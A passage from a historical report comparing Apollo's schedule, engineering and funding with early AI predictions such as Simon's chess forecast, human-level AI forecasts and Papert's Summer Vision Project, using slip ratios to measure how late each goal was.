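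Von Braun's team resisted Mueller's ideas because they had learned from failures to change one major thing at a time. *Original Apollo Saturn V Test Program* quotes von Braun's recollection that the ideas had "an unrealistic ring". But partial tests of so large a rocket could not closely reproduce the flight of the finished vehicle. Water is much denser than liquid hydrogen, so a rocket with water ballast would be far shorter and would bend and fly differently. The engineers could have used liquid hydrogen as ballast in full-sized upper stages, but von Braun later said that they might as well burn it.

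Mueller was gambling that ground tests could replace much of what engineers would have learned from the extra flights. A first-stage failure on an all-up flight would destroy the two upper stages and the spacecraft before they could be tested. If each stage had a 90% chance of working on its first flight, the chance of all three working would be only 73%.

In Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun concludes that without all-up testing the first landing could not have taken place as early as 1969. He thought NASA would have wanted at least ten uncrewed flights before launching a crew, whereas it flew only two. Mueller's schedule allowed about two months between launches, so eight more flights would have taken about 16 months and pushed the landing to late 1970. Even the six uncrewed flights in the 1962 plan would have added about eight months and missed the deadline.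 These estimates may exaggerate the saving, because NASA could have flown some of the extra tests while it was waiting for the lunar module. But NASA met the deadline with only five months to spare, so all-up testing made the difference if it saved more than that.

### The F-1 engine

The all-up flights depended on the F-1 engine, which had been in development since before Kennedy's speech. Five F-1s powered the Saturn V's first stage. The F-1 used the same basic technology as Rocketdyne's earlier engines, but nobody had built an engine nearly as large, and according to Aviation History, some of Kennedy's science advisers said it was too big to work.

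On 28 June 1962, combustion instability destroyed the engine on a test stand in California. Fuel and liquid oxygen enter an engine through the injector, a plate full of small holes, and burn just below it. A brief rise in pressure on one side of the chamber can change how the propellants mix and burn there, which strengthens the pressure wave. The wave can then grow enough to break the engine within a fraction of a second. Instability occurred ten more times, and two of those episodes also destroyed the engine.

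This was the closest Apollo came to a research problem. Engineers knew the underlying physics but could not use it to calculate which injector would be stable. They also had no alternative engine, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*. Marshall set up a group called Project Go under Jerry Thompson, one of its engine specialists, and brought in engineers from Rocketdyne and combustion experts from around the country. They worked on the injector for about two years, and Rocketdyne ran some 2,000 tests.

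The group made progress by learning to cause instability on purpose, since waiting for it to occur would have taken a long time and a test without it proved little. Engineers set off a small bomb in the combustion chamber while the engine was running. In a good design, the disturbance would die away. They added baffles, metal dividers that stick out from the injector and break up waves crossing its face, and found that the engine recovered from repeated explosions. According to GPS Daily's *Solving combustion instability and saving Americas first trips to the Moon*, the 65 engines that flew on 13 Saturn Vs between 1967 and 1973 had no trouble with instability.

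The F-1 engine weakens the claim that Apollo needed no discoveries, since nobody in June 1962 could have told Kennedy which change would fix its unstable combustion. But the engineers had advantages that researchers often lack. They knew exactly what success would look like, they could test a new idea in days, and smaller engines had already shown that stable combustion was possible. More money could pay for more tests but couldn't guarantee an answer. NASA had started the F-1 early enough to spend two years on the problem and still meet its end-of-decade deadline. If the same work had taken five years, the first Saturn V would have been late and Apollo would probably have missed its date.

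### The fire, the late lander and Apollo 8

By the end of 1966 the schedule had been steady for more than two years, with a landing expected in March 1968. On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 command module killed Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Reviewers found poor wiring, an inadequate escape system, and a cabin full of pure oxygen, in which fire spreads very quickly. NASA flew no astronauts for the next 20 months.

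Pressure to meet the target date contributed to the accident. The flight controller Gene Kranz told his team afterwards, "We were too gung-ho about the schedule" (Haigh, 2019, *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?*). He said that every part of the programme had been in trouble and that nobody had stood up to stop it. A target date leads people to find faster ways of working, but it also gives them a reason to overlook faults.

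After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA redesigned the command module, including its hatch, while work on the rest of Apollo continued. NASA estimates that the fire delayed the overall schedule by more than a year. But it also reports that no lunar module capable of landing was available until the summer of 1969, so a landing would have had to wait even if the command module had been ready. The fire therefore probably delayed the first landing by less than it delayed the first crewed flight.

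The Saturn V first flew on 9 November 1967, as Apollo 4, ten months later than Mueller had scheduled in 1963. All three stages worked almost perfectly. Low writes that the second flight, Apollo 6, on 4 April 1968, had major failures caused by defects in the rocket's propulsion system and in the section joining it to the spacecraft, which had not shown up on Apollo 4. Engineers ran a large programme of ground tests and changed the hardware. Within weeks of the flight, managers were planning to put astronauts on the third Saturn V, even though Mueller's rule required two successful flights first and Apollo 6 had been only a partial success.

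The third rocket was supposed to carry the first crewed lunar module on a test in Earth orbit in December 1968. By August it was clear the lander would not be ready. Instead of waiting, managers provisionally decided to send Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon without a lander. Flying the command module alone in Earth orbit would have repeated Apollo 7, which was due to fly in October on a smaller rocket. They also had a technical reason, because the uncrewed Lunar Orbiter probes had shown that navigation near the Moon was harder to calculate than expected. They left the final decision until Apollo 7 had flown for 11 days without a significant fault.

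Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968. Its success let NASA skip a planned test of the command module and lander in high Earth orbit, so the lander's first crewed flight could take place on Apollo 9 in March 1969 without delaying the landing. Managers then considered attempting a landing on the next flight, but decided that too much was still unknown about how the lander would behave near the Moon. They used Apollo 10 in May as a rehearsal that stopped short of the surface.

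On Apollo 10 the temperature of a fuel cell, which supplied the spacecraft's electricity, began to swing. Low's engineers had to understand why before Apollo 11 flew two months later. They analysed the system mathematically, tested a complete fuel cell and found that the swings could never grow large enough to be dangerous. Low thought the same problem might have taken a year or more as a research assignment. His team finished in weeks because it only needed to know whether the fault was safe and how a crew could avoid it.

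Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969. If they had failed, NASA could have tried again with Apollo 12 before the end of the year.

### What the money bought

Congress gave Apollo money quickly. The original budget request for fiscal 1962 included only $29.5 million for it, and the final appropriation was $160 million, according to Apollo Explorer. The table shows funding in later years for the whole programme and its three most expensive parts, using figures from *Chariots for Apollo* that exclude buildings and the salaries of NASA staff.

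| Fiscal year | Apollo, total ($ million) | Command and service modules | Lunar module | Saturn V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 160 | – | – | – |
| 1963 | 617 | 345 | 123 | – |
| 1964 | 2,244 | 546 | 135 | 763 |
| 1965 | 2,615 | 578 | 243 | 965 |
| 1966 | 2,967 | 615 | 311 | 1,177 |
| 1967 | 2,916 | 560 | 473 | 1,136 |
| 1968 | 2,556 | 455 | 400 | 999 |
| 1969 | 2,025 | 346 | 326 | 534 |

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 money, including buildings, salaries and the later landings, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. NASA received 5.3% of the federal budget in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. In *Apollo 11*, Casey Dreier of The Planetary Society puts NASA's peak share lower, at about 4.4% in 1966. Apollo alone took 32% of federal research and development spending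 at its height, according to Seamans.

The workforce grew just as fast. Contractors had 36,500 people on NASA work in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965. NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 by 1966, according to American Spacecraft. At the peak, more than 400,000 people worked for NASA directly or through its contractors.

Webb also built a margin into the budget, as he had into the date. NASA first estimated Apollo's cost at about $20 billion, but in 1963 he gave Congress a projection of more than $35 billion for the agency through 1970. He wanted NASA to be able to finish even if Congress voted less than he asked for, as it did in the later 1960s.

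It is less clear what even more money would have achieved. In 1962 Holmes wanted more than $400 million extra for Apollo that year. He told Kennedy that it could speed the programme up, but privately believed that NASA needed it just to stop the schedule from slipping. Webb refused to ask for the money or to take it from NASA's science budget. Holmes complained to journalists, and on 21 November Kennedy called the two men and their colleagues to the White House.

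Webb argued that a crash programme could slow Apollo down. He feared that NASA would neglect projects the landing needed but that were not formally part of Apollo, such as Surveyor and Centaur. Surveyor was the probe that would test the lunar soil. Centaur was a rocket stage that was giving NASA its first experience with liquid hydrogen, which the Saturn V's upper stages would burn. Webb also thought that if Kennedy publicly put Apollo above everything else, aircraft companies with idle engineers would use the statement to demand more work. Kennedy did not ask Congress for the money.

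Holmes was right that the schedule was slipping, as Mueller found a year later, but Mueller recovered the time by changing the tests. The lunar module is stronger evidence against Holmes's case for more money. Its designers had enough people, and NASA judged that extra money would not have sped them up. The budget figures partly support that judgement. Between 1966 and 1967 NASA raised the lunar module's funding by 52% while Apollo's total fell slightly, and the module was still the last part to be ready.

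But that money came late. In fiscal 1964 the lunar module received only a quarter as much as the command and service modules. The Planetary Society argues that space projects without healthy early funding leave hard problems unsolved and miss their deadlines, and the lander may be a mild example. NASA's judgement also leaves out the time lost to indecision. The agency could not order a lander until it chose its route in July 1962, eight months after it hired North American to build the command module. Choosing the route earlier might have saved more time than any budget supplement.

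The evidence fits the view that Apollo had enough money to work on several hard problems at once, pay for thousands of tests, and choose the better-proven of two designs even when it cost more. Additional money would have helped only if it shortened the critical path.

### How firm the political will was

Kennedy was less committed to Apollo than the speech suggests. About ten days after giving it, he met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna and proposed a joint Moon mission, but Khrushchev was not interested. Kennedy repeated the proposal in a speech at the United Nations in September 1963, and Khrushchev was again unenthusiastic. Kennedy was killed that November, and the idea faded under Lyndon Johnson.

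If Khrushchev had accepted, American engineers would have had to agree on designs and dates with a government that kept its own rockets secret. Working together probably would not have sped up the landing. It would also have ended the race that justified the spending, so Apollo's political support depended partly on his refusal.

In polls through most of the 1960s, more Americans said the Moon landing was not worth its cost than said it was. Webb could not rely on public support, so he worked on Congress and the president. He lobbied for Johnson's civil rights bill in 1964 and used the president's gratitude to win support for NASA. He told committees that even a small cut would lose the chance of a landing within the decade, and after Kennedy's death he presented Apollo as a tribute to him. Haigh adds that Johnson's very large majorities in Congress made the money easier to get.

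Apollo's funding fell by almost a third between 1966 and 1969. This was partly because commitment was fading and Congress was cutting NASA's requests. But large engineering projects also normally cost the most a few years before they finish, when design and testing are at their height. By 1967 NASA had built most of its new facilities and developed most of its engines. The cuts did more damage to what might have followed Apollo than to the first landing.

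Apollo needed less political will than people often suppose. Presidents and Congress had to fund it heavily for about five years and then not cancel it for three more. The Soviet threat and Webb's skill helped, as did Kennedy's death and Johnson's majorities, which nobody could have foreseen in 1961. A goal that took 20 years would have needed the same support from several more presidents and Congresses.

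### How close Apollo came to missing the date

Apollo took about a quarter longer than NASA's target of late 1967 allowed, a slip ratio of about 1.24, but it met the public deadline with a ratio of 0.95. The landing fell within the decade only because NASA's target was two years ahead of that deadline. tgangale1 concludes that NASA very nearly missed the deadline, and the November 1967 schedule, which put the landing in December 1969, supports this.

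Luck also played a part, though some of the apparent luck was good engineering. Officials had expected half of the ten Saturn I launches to fail, according to *Stages to Saturn*, and none did. If each launch had really had a one-half chance of failing, the chance of ten successes in a row would have been about one in a thousand, so it is much more likely that the officials were too pessimistic. Ground testing explains some of the difference. Of the Apollo spacecraft components that had seemed ready to install, 5% failed when engineers shook them and 10.3% failed when engineers heated and cooled them. Low thought that if those faults had appeared in flight, NASA might still have been waiting for its first landing.

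Luck mattered most in the last year. Apollo 8, 9, 10 and 11 all carried crews on a rocket that had flown only twice before Apollo 8. If each flight had a 5% chance of an accident serious enough to ground the programme for more than five months, NASA would have had an 81% chance of getting through all four without one. At 10% per flight, that falls to 66%. Nobody knows the true figures, but a sensible observer in November 1968 would not have treated the deadline as safe. Apollo also had bad luck with the fire, and recovering from it used up much of the schedule's margin.

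Without this margin and luck, Apollo would probably have been late, but only by months or a few years. The worst official estimate from inside the programme, Mueller's warning of a landing in 1971, corresponds to a slip ratio of between 1.1 and 1.2 against the end of the decade. A fatal accident in 1969 might have added another year or two. Either delay would have broken Kennedy's promise and changed how people remember Apollo.

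## A computer as world chess champion within ten years

Herbert Simon made the chess prediction in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, six weeks after the launch of Sputnik. It was the first of four, all for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
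4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

Simon and Newell wrote the address for specialists in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. They argued that the field had so far handled only well-structured problems, meaning those that can be stated in numbers and solved with a known, practical method. Most executive decisions don't fit that description. In one of their examples, a manager drafting a sick-leave policy has to find the right words, not numbers. Simon claimed to have the "elements of a theory" for problems like these. In the long extracts that the blog Conversable Economist reprints, he based the ten-year prediction on "these developments" and on the speed of research in the field.

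### What Simon and Newell had seen

Newell committed himself to studying machine thinking in September 1954, after hearing a talk about a program that learned to recognise letters. Within months he had designed a program that would learn to play good chess, though he never built it. He then moved to Pittsburgh to write a chess program with Simon and Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer. Simon (1997) writes in *Allen Newell* that the three turned from chess to geometry and then to logic for "technical and accidental reasons". They simulated the resulting program, the Logic Theorist, by hand in December 1955 and ran it on a computer the following summer. It started from the statement it had to prove and worked backwards towards the axioms, using rules of thumb to choose which steps to try.

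Newell had gone from a first idea to a working program in less than two years. In the summer of 1957, he and Simon studied a record of one person solving logic problems and drew from it a method called means-ends analysis. The solver compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and applies an operation that has reduced such differences before. The method was not specific to logic, which probably made fast progress on other problems look likely when Simon spoke that November. Simon also mentioned a computer that designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, but warned that successful programs of this type were "still very few".

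For chess itself the evidence was thin. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts Alex Bernstein's program of 1957, probably the first to play complete games, at an Elo rating of about 800, while warning that the sources are not very reliable. Elo ratings predict results from the difference d between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

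A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. A world champion is rated at about 2,800, so a program rated at 800 should score about one point in 100,000 games against one. Simon's prediction required a gain of around 2,000 points in ten years.

Herbert Simon's own team did not publish its chess program until 1958, and the program needed more than an hour per move, according to Dr. Dobb's. Hans Berliner, a strong player who later wrote chess programs, laughed when he compared the program with Simon's prediction. In a tribute reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Berliner recalls that it had never played a tournament game and showed serious weaknesses even against modest opponents.

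The Logic Theorist was also weaker evidence for chess than it looked. A program that searches for a proof can overlook several promising steps and still succeed, because it needs only one path from the theorem to the axioms and can check that the path is sound. Nothing on a chessboard shows whether a move is good. The move has to survive every reply the opponent could make, and a player who overlooks one strong reply may lose the game.

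### The cost of looking ahead

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It lists its own legal moves, the replies to each, and so on, forming a branching structure called a game tree. Each level of the tree is a half-move, or one move by one side. At some depth the program has to stop and score the positions it has reached, mainly by counting the pieces. It then works back up the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move.

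*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives the average number of legal moves in a chess position as about 35. A program that looks eight half-moves ahead (four by each side) therefore has to score 35⁸ positions, or about 2.25 trillion. At a million positions a second, choosing a single move would take 26 days. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who described in 1950 how a computer could play chess, thought even that speed was very optimistic.

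Pruning leaves out branches of the tree, and alpha-beta pruning leaves out only those that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose a program has found that move A leads to an even game at worst. It then turns to move B and finds that it would lose a queen to the first reply it examines. It can drop B without examining the other 34 replies, because B is already worse than A wherever they lead.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it always happens to try the best one first, the number of positions to score at a depth of D half-moves falls to

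35^⌈D/2⌉ + 35^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean that D/2 is rounded up in the first term and down in the second. For eight half-moves this is 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million. The program that needed 26 days would now need three seconds.

| Half-moves ahead | Positions without pruning | Positions with the best possible alpha-beta pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
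| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 3.0 million |
| 10 | 2,760 trillion | 105 million |
| 12 | 3.4 million trillion | 3.7 billion |

Even with perfect pruning, every two extra half-moves multiply the work by 35. Each extra half-move therefore multiplies it by about six on average (the square root of 35 is 5.9), so a computer six times as fast can search only one half-move further. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how much an extra half-move improved play by matching versions of his program Belle, searching to different depths, against each other. Between depths of four and six half-moves, each extra one added about 250 rating points, and at greater depths the gain was smaller.

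Human players avoid most of this work because they consider only a few moves in each position. Shannon had described both selective and exhaustive search, and expected exhaustive search to fail because chess was too complex. Simon and Newell also wanted programs to search selectively, as people do. But nobody could write down how a strong player knows which moves to ignore. Programs that discarded moves that looked unpromising sometimes discarded the best one. After reviewing almost thirty years of attempts, Marsland advised programmers to avoid most such methods.

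### From Mac Hack to Deep Blue

In 1967, the year of Simon's deadline, the best chess program was Mac Hack Six, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which could beat most casual players. The table shows how chess programs progressed from there. Its last column uses the pruning formula to estimate how many half-moves ahead each machine could search in three minutes, the average time per move in a serious game. Real programs pruned less well than the formula assumes but searched some lines of play much further.

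| Date | Program | Playing strength | Positions per second | Half-moves in three minutes, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack Six | Above most casual players | – | – |
| About 1977 | Chess 4.6 | World computer champion | 2,600 | 6 |
| 1983 | Belle | First computer master | 160,000 | 8 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Grandmaster, above 2,650 on the US scale | 700,000 | 10 |
| 1993–94 | Deep Thought II | Close to 2,600 on the international scale | 3–5 million | 10 |
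| February 1996 | Deep Blue | Lost 4–2 to Kasparov | 100 million | 12 |
| May 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ | 200 million | 12 |

The speed of the leading programs doubled roughly every 16 months between Chess 4.6 and Deep Blue. Some of this gain came from faster general-purpose computers and some from chips designed for chess. Belle was built around such circuits. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, Belle cost $17,000, and in 1982 it beat Cray Blitz, which ran on a $10 million supercomputer.

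Belle had also won a playoff for the 1980 world computer championship against a program called Chaos. A history of the field, in a book with a preface by Thompson (1990), calls this win perhaps the best evidence until then that deeper search more than made up for a lack of chess knowledge. Many AI researchers had found that idea hard to accept. Cray Blitz began as a selective program, but its programmers stopped discarding moves once they had a faster computer.

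Opinion was still divided on whether a computer could become world champion. In a 1989 interview translated in *Chess and Computers*, Garry Kasparov called the idea "ridiculous", and he beat Deep Thought 2–0 that year. Thompson wrote a few months later that the goal was in sight, and the book's editors thought it might take a few more years, though it ultimately took seven.

Deep Blue never held the title, because the championship was open only to humans. But Simon was clearly predicting that a computer would be the best player in the world, and a win over the reigning champion is a fair test of that. The slip ratio of about 4 depends on this reading. Read literally, his prediction could not have failed while computers were barred, because he had made an exception for that case.

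### Discoveries, hardware and money

Slow hardware explains most of the delay. Deep Blue could score about 36 billion positions in three minutes. The computer that ran Chess 4.6 came nearly a decade after Simon's deadline, and it would have needed 160 days to score that many positions. At that rate, a game of 40 moves would have taken it more than 17 years.

Better programs would have required less speed. In 2001 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title the year before, went through the Deep Blue games with the commercial program Fritz on a laptop. He was shocked to find that Fritz, with no special chips, played better than Deep Blue. With the methods of 2001, programmers might have beaten the champion several years before 1997, but they would still have had little chance in 1967.

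Computer chess needed only fairly modest discoveries. One was alpha-beta pruning, which appeared at almost the same time as the prediction. John McCarthy remarked that people use this kind of reasoning whenever they play, yet Shannon, Bernstein and the computing pioneer Alan Turing had all overlooked it. Newell, Shaw and Simon described a form of pruning in 1958. Later improvements included a memory for positions already scored, which Mac Hack used, and better ways of ordering moves. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, attributes progress in computer games to better understanding, better algorithms and faster hardware, without ranking them.

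Simon was counting on the discovery of how to program a strong player's judgement, but it did not come in time to matter. Berliner thought it was hopeless until programs could learn with neural networks. In 2017 AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, reached a rating of nearly 3,500. If Simon's prediction had required a champion that chose moves by learned judgement, its slip ratio would have been about 6.

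Small budgets also caused some of the delay. The core IBM team had three people, and by early 1996 the company had put almost 25 person-years into the project, according to Chabris in *The Last Human Champion?*. IBM nearly cancelled it more than once. One of the three, Joe Hoane, worked 12 to 14 hours a day for over two months to get the machine running for the first match.

By a rough calculation, 1,250 copies of Belle would have matched Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second. At $17,000 each, they would have cost about $21 million, less than a thousandth of the price of Apollo. They could not have shared the work perfectly, because each branch of an alpha-beta search depends on results from earlier branches, and Belle's programmers knew less than Deep Blue's. Still, a government as determined to have a chess champion as Kennedy was to reach the Moon might have had one by the late 1980s.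 That would have cut the slip ratio to about 3, though no budget could have bought enough computing power in 1967.

By the report's earlier test, chess became engineering-limited in the early 1980s. Programmers then knew that deeper search produced stronger play, could estimate how much each increase in speed would add, and knew how to build faster chips. Ratings also rose predictably. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Chess did not meet the test in 1958, because nobody could have known then that faster computers would be enough, and Shannon had given good reasons to expect that they would not be.

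Even after this change, the work ran late. IBM hired Deep Thought's builders soon after the 1989 match, and they planned to have a machine with 1,000 chess processors ready for Kasparov by 1992. That gave them three years, counting from the start of 1990 to the end of 1992. The machine, with about 200 processors, first played him after six years and beat him after more than seven, so the slip ratio was about 2 for the machine and 2.5 for the victory. Apollo's ratio against its internal target was about 1.2. This is only one project, but it suggests that an engineering-limited goal can still slip badly when very few people are working on it.

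### The theorem, the music and the psychology

The theorem prediction took at least as long as the chess one. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, but they had worked out the strategy themselves and used the machine to check a large number of cases. The next candidate came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois proved the Robbins conjecture of the 1930s, which says that any system obeying three particular equations is a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Sullivan (1997) points out in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* that the program did not discover the theorem, since Herbert Robbins had already posed the problem. Mathematicians could also dispute how important the theorem was.

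AI removed both doubts in 2026. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao judged it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

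People had posed these problems too. But the first two conjectures turned out to be false, so the machine did more than prove a statement that mathematicians already believed. The slip ratio for the theorem prediction is about 3.9 if the Robbins proof counts and 6.9 if only the results of 2026 do. The later date seems closer to what Simon meant by "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".

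Chess programmers had won mainly by running a known method on faster machines. The 2026 proofs came from models that had learned from enormous amounts of text, and researchers in 1957 did not know how to build such models. The theorem prediction depended on unsolved research problems for much longer.

It is hard to say when the music prediction came true, because Simon did not specify which critics would have to be impressed, or how many. The date could be put anywhere from almost immediately to decades later. Simon told his audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the style of Palestrina, and that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. The psychology prediction is a little easier to score, because its full wording requires theories to be programs or statements about programs, and most theories in 1967 were neither. Sullivan, writing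 thirty years after the deadline, believed computer models of thought had become influential but found it hard to say anything about "most" theories in so varied a field.

### Simon's defence

In September 1998, William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. Simon gave the reference in his reply, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He also wrote that in the same position he would make the four predictions again, for the same reasons ("Some people never seem to learn."), and that he regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology".

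Simon did not explain what the success consisted of, but Berliner often discussed the subject with him. According to Berliner, Simon thought such predictions were important because they motivated a field to pursue certain goals, and he compared them to Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. On that view, the ten years were closer to a target date than a forecast.

Some evidence suggests that Simon helped bring the result about. He met Berliner in 1967 and encouraged him to visit Carnegie Mellon University, where Berliner became a graduate student two years later. The university grew into a centre of computer chess, and the students who built Deep Thought there went on to build Deep Blue. But they succeeded with a method that had little to do with Simon's theory of human problem solving, and his prediction may have mattered less to them than the presence of other chess programmers.

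The defence also came long after the event. In 1957 Simon said his predictions were "to be realized within the next ten years". Five years later Webb gave Kennedy a target date for the Moon landing and the odds of missing it. Simon gave no odds, so an operations researcher at the banquet who wanted to plan around his dates could not have known that he might be satisfied with a chess champion in 1997.

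## Human-level machine intelligence within a generation

Simon's chess prediction was easy to score because the title of world champion is well defined. He and Minsky also gave dates for human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, but those predictions were much vaguer about what would count as success.

### What Simon and Minsky said

In his 1957 address, Simon said that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave a deadline in *The New Science of Management Decision* (Simon, 1960), writing that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He repeated the claim in *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), so some people count the twenty years from then. AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions, gives his deadline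 as 1985.

Simon's estimates varied even within 1960. Haigh quotes two more in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM). Simon expected researchers to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities "within the next decade" and machines to be capable of "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years".

Muehlhauser is not sure that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to list jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage, including rough manual work, driving earth-moving equipment and face-to-face services. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) gives the example of a person who is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work. It may still be more efficient to give the colleague all the secretarial work.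 Similarly, machines could be able to do every job while people kept some of them. Simon drew this distinction himself, so it seems fair to hold him to "any work".

Minsky was more careful in 1961, when he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. The word "may" makes that claim impossible to refute. Minsky (1967), in *Computation*, went further and said he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". He did not define "few" or "generation". AGIRecord takes a generation to be thirty years, but twenty would also be reasonable.

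The prediction with the clearest test of success has the least reliable source. Darrach (1970) reported in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, that Minsky had predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, tell jokes, grease a car, fight and play "office politics". Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Darrach also misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, who helped to lead the Shakey project, said his team had never demonstrated anything to Darrach.

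| Prediction | Deadline | What would have counted as success | Minimum slip ratio in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | 1980 | Machines able to do any work a person can do | 3.3 |
| Simon, 1965 | 1985 | The same | 3.1 |
| Minsky, 1967 | 1987 to 1997 | Few kinds of intellectual work beyond machines | 2 to 3 |
| Attributed to Minsky, 1970 | 1973 to 1978 | The abilities of an average person, with five examples | 7 to 19 |

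The last column assumes that nobody has yet met the goal. Minsky's 1967 prediction has a lower ratio than the chess prediction mainly because he allowed more time. A ten-year forecast that is thirty years late has a slip ratio of 4, while a thirty-year forecast that is equally late has a ratio of 2.

### Why nobody could write a parts list

Claude Shannon explained the difficulty in a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes at length. A computer can carry out any operation that somebody can describe exactly and in full, but nobody could describe the brain that way. The hardest tasks for computers included recognising patterns and using judgement. Two years later, Shannon wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, his figure for the number of neurons in the brain, engineers would not know how to connect them.

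Von Braun's engineers could turn the tenfold increase in rocket power he wanted into specifications for engines and tanks. Engineers could learn from Shannon's number how many components to buy, but not what any of them should do.

AI researchers had not filled this gap by the end of the decade. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at MIT, 1970-1971*, a request to the Pentagon's research agency, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert described their various goals as bound together by a "search for principles of intelligent behavior".

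### The Summer Vision Project

Researchers could still divide the work into tasks, and Papert had done so for vision. On 7 July 1966, in *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), he proposed that MIT's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". He chose vision partly because he thought people could work on its sub-problems independently. He defined ten parts and named eleven people to write or advise on them.

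The program would start with a picture from an electronic camera. It would group neighbouring points with similar colour or texture into regions, trace the outline of each region and describe its shape. It would then name the objects by matching these descriptions against models of known objects. In July the workers would use non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with plain faces against a plain background. In August they would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

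Some of the parts were ordinary programming, while others contained problems that nobody had solved.

| Part of the plan | What the program had to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Picture model and property lists | Record the regions it had found and their sizes | Ordinary programming |
| Curve properties | Decide whether a given outline was straight, convex or smooth | Mostly known geometry |
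| Choice of surface measures | Pick the colour or texture measures that suited a scene | The best choice depends on what is in the scene |
| Region proposal | Group points with constant surface properties | Shadows split one object into several regions, and similar colours merge several objects into one |
| Global surface properties | Use shading and highlights to judge a surface | Shading depends on the lighting as well as the shape |
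| Object identification | Match regions with known objects | It needs correct regions, and cups and tools vary a great deal |

The division works for the July objects because every face has its own colour. Each region is therefore a face, and the program can then identify the object the faces belong to. A cigarette pack is harder because its writing and coloured bands form regions that are not faces. The program can ignore those regions only if it has already recognised the pack, but the part that recognises packs comes last and needs the correct regions before it can start.

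Papert recognized some of this when he wrote that separating objects from their background was "really inseparable in practice" from describing the regions, which he had listed as a separate goal. Engineers could specify what each of the lunar module's 36 connecting wires carried, but the part of a vision program that finds regions may need almost any information the program has about light, materials and objects.

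The summer workers did write programs. Leslie Lamport, whose job was to keep track of the regions, recalls writing some in *Summer Vision Programs*. But computer vision was still a major research subject for the group several years later, and *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) describes it in detail. *The summer vision project* (Jayatilaka, 2023), a computer scientist's blog, says that researchers have still not completed Papert's plan. It also describes the plan as an attempt to solve most of computer vision in one summer, which is unfair, since Papert promised only a significant part of one system.

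Programs became good at naming everyday objects in photographs only in the 2010s, after researchers trained large neural networks on more than a million labelled pictures. Such a network learns to detect edges, textures and whole objects in a single training process, so it has no separate part for each of Papert's tasks. With ten times as many students, Papert might have finished all ten programs sooner, but they would probably still have failed on ordinary scenes.

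### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had warned about this kind of plan a year earlier. RAND recruited him as a consultant through his brother Stuart, who worked with computers there, according to Brey (2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that researchers in game playing, problem solving and translation had all quickly succeeded with simple tasks, made optimistic predictions, and then run into unexpected difficulties.

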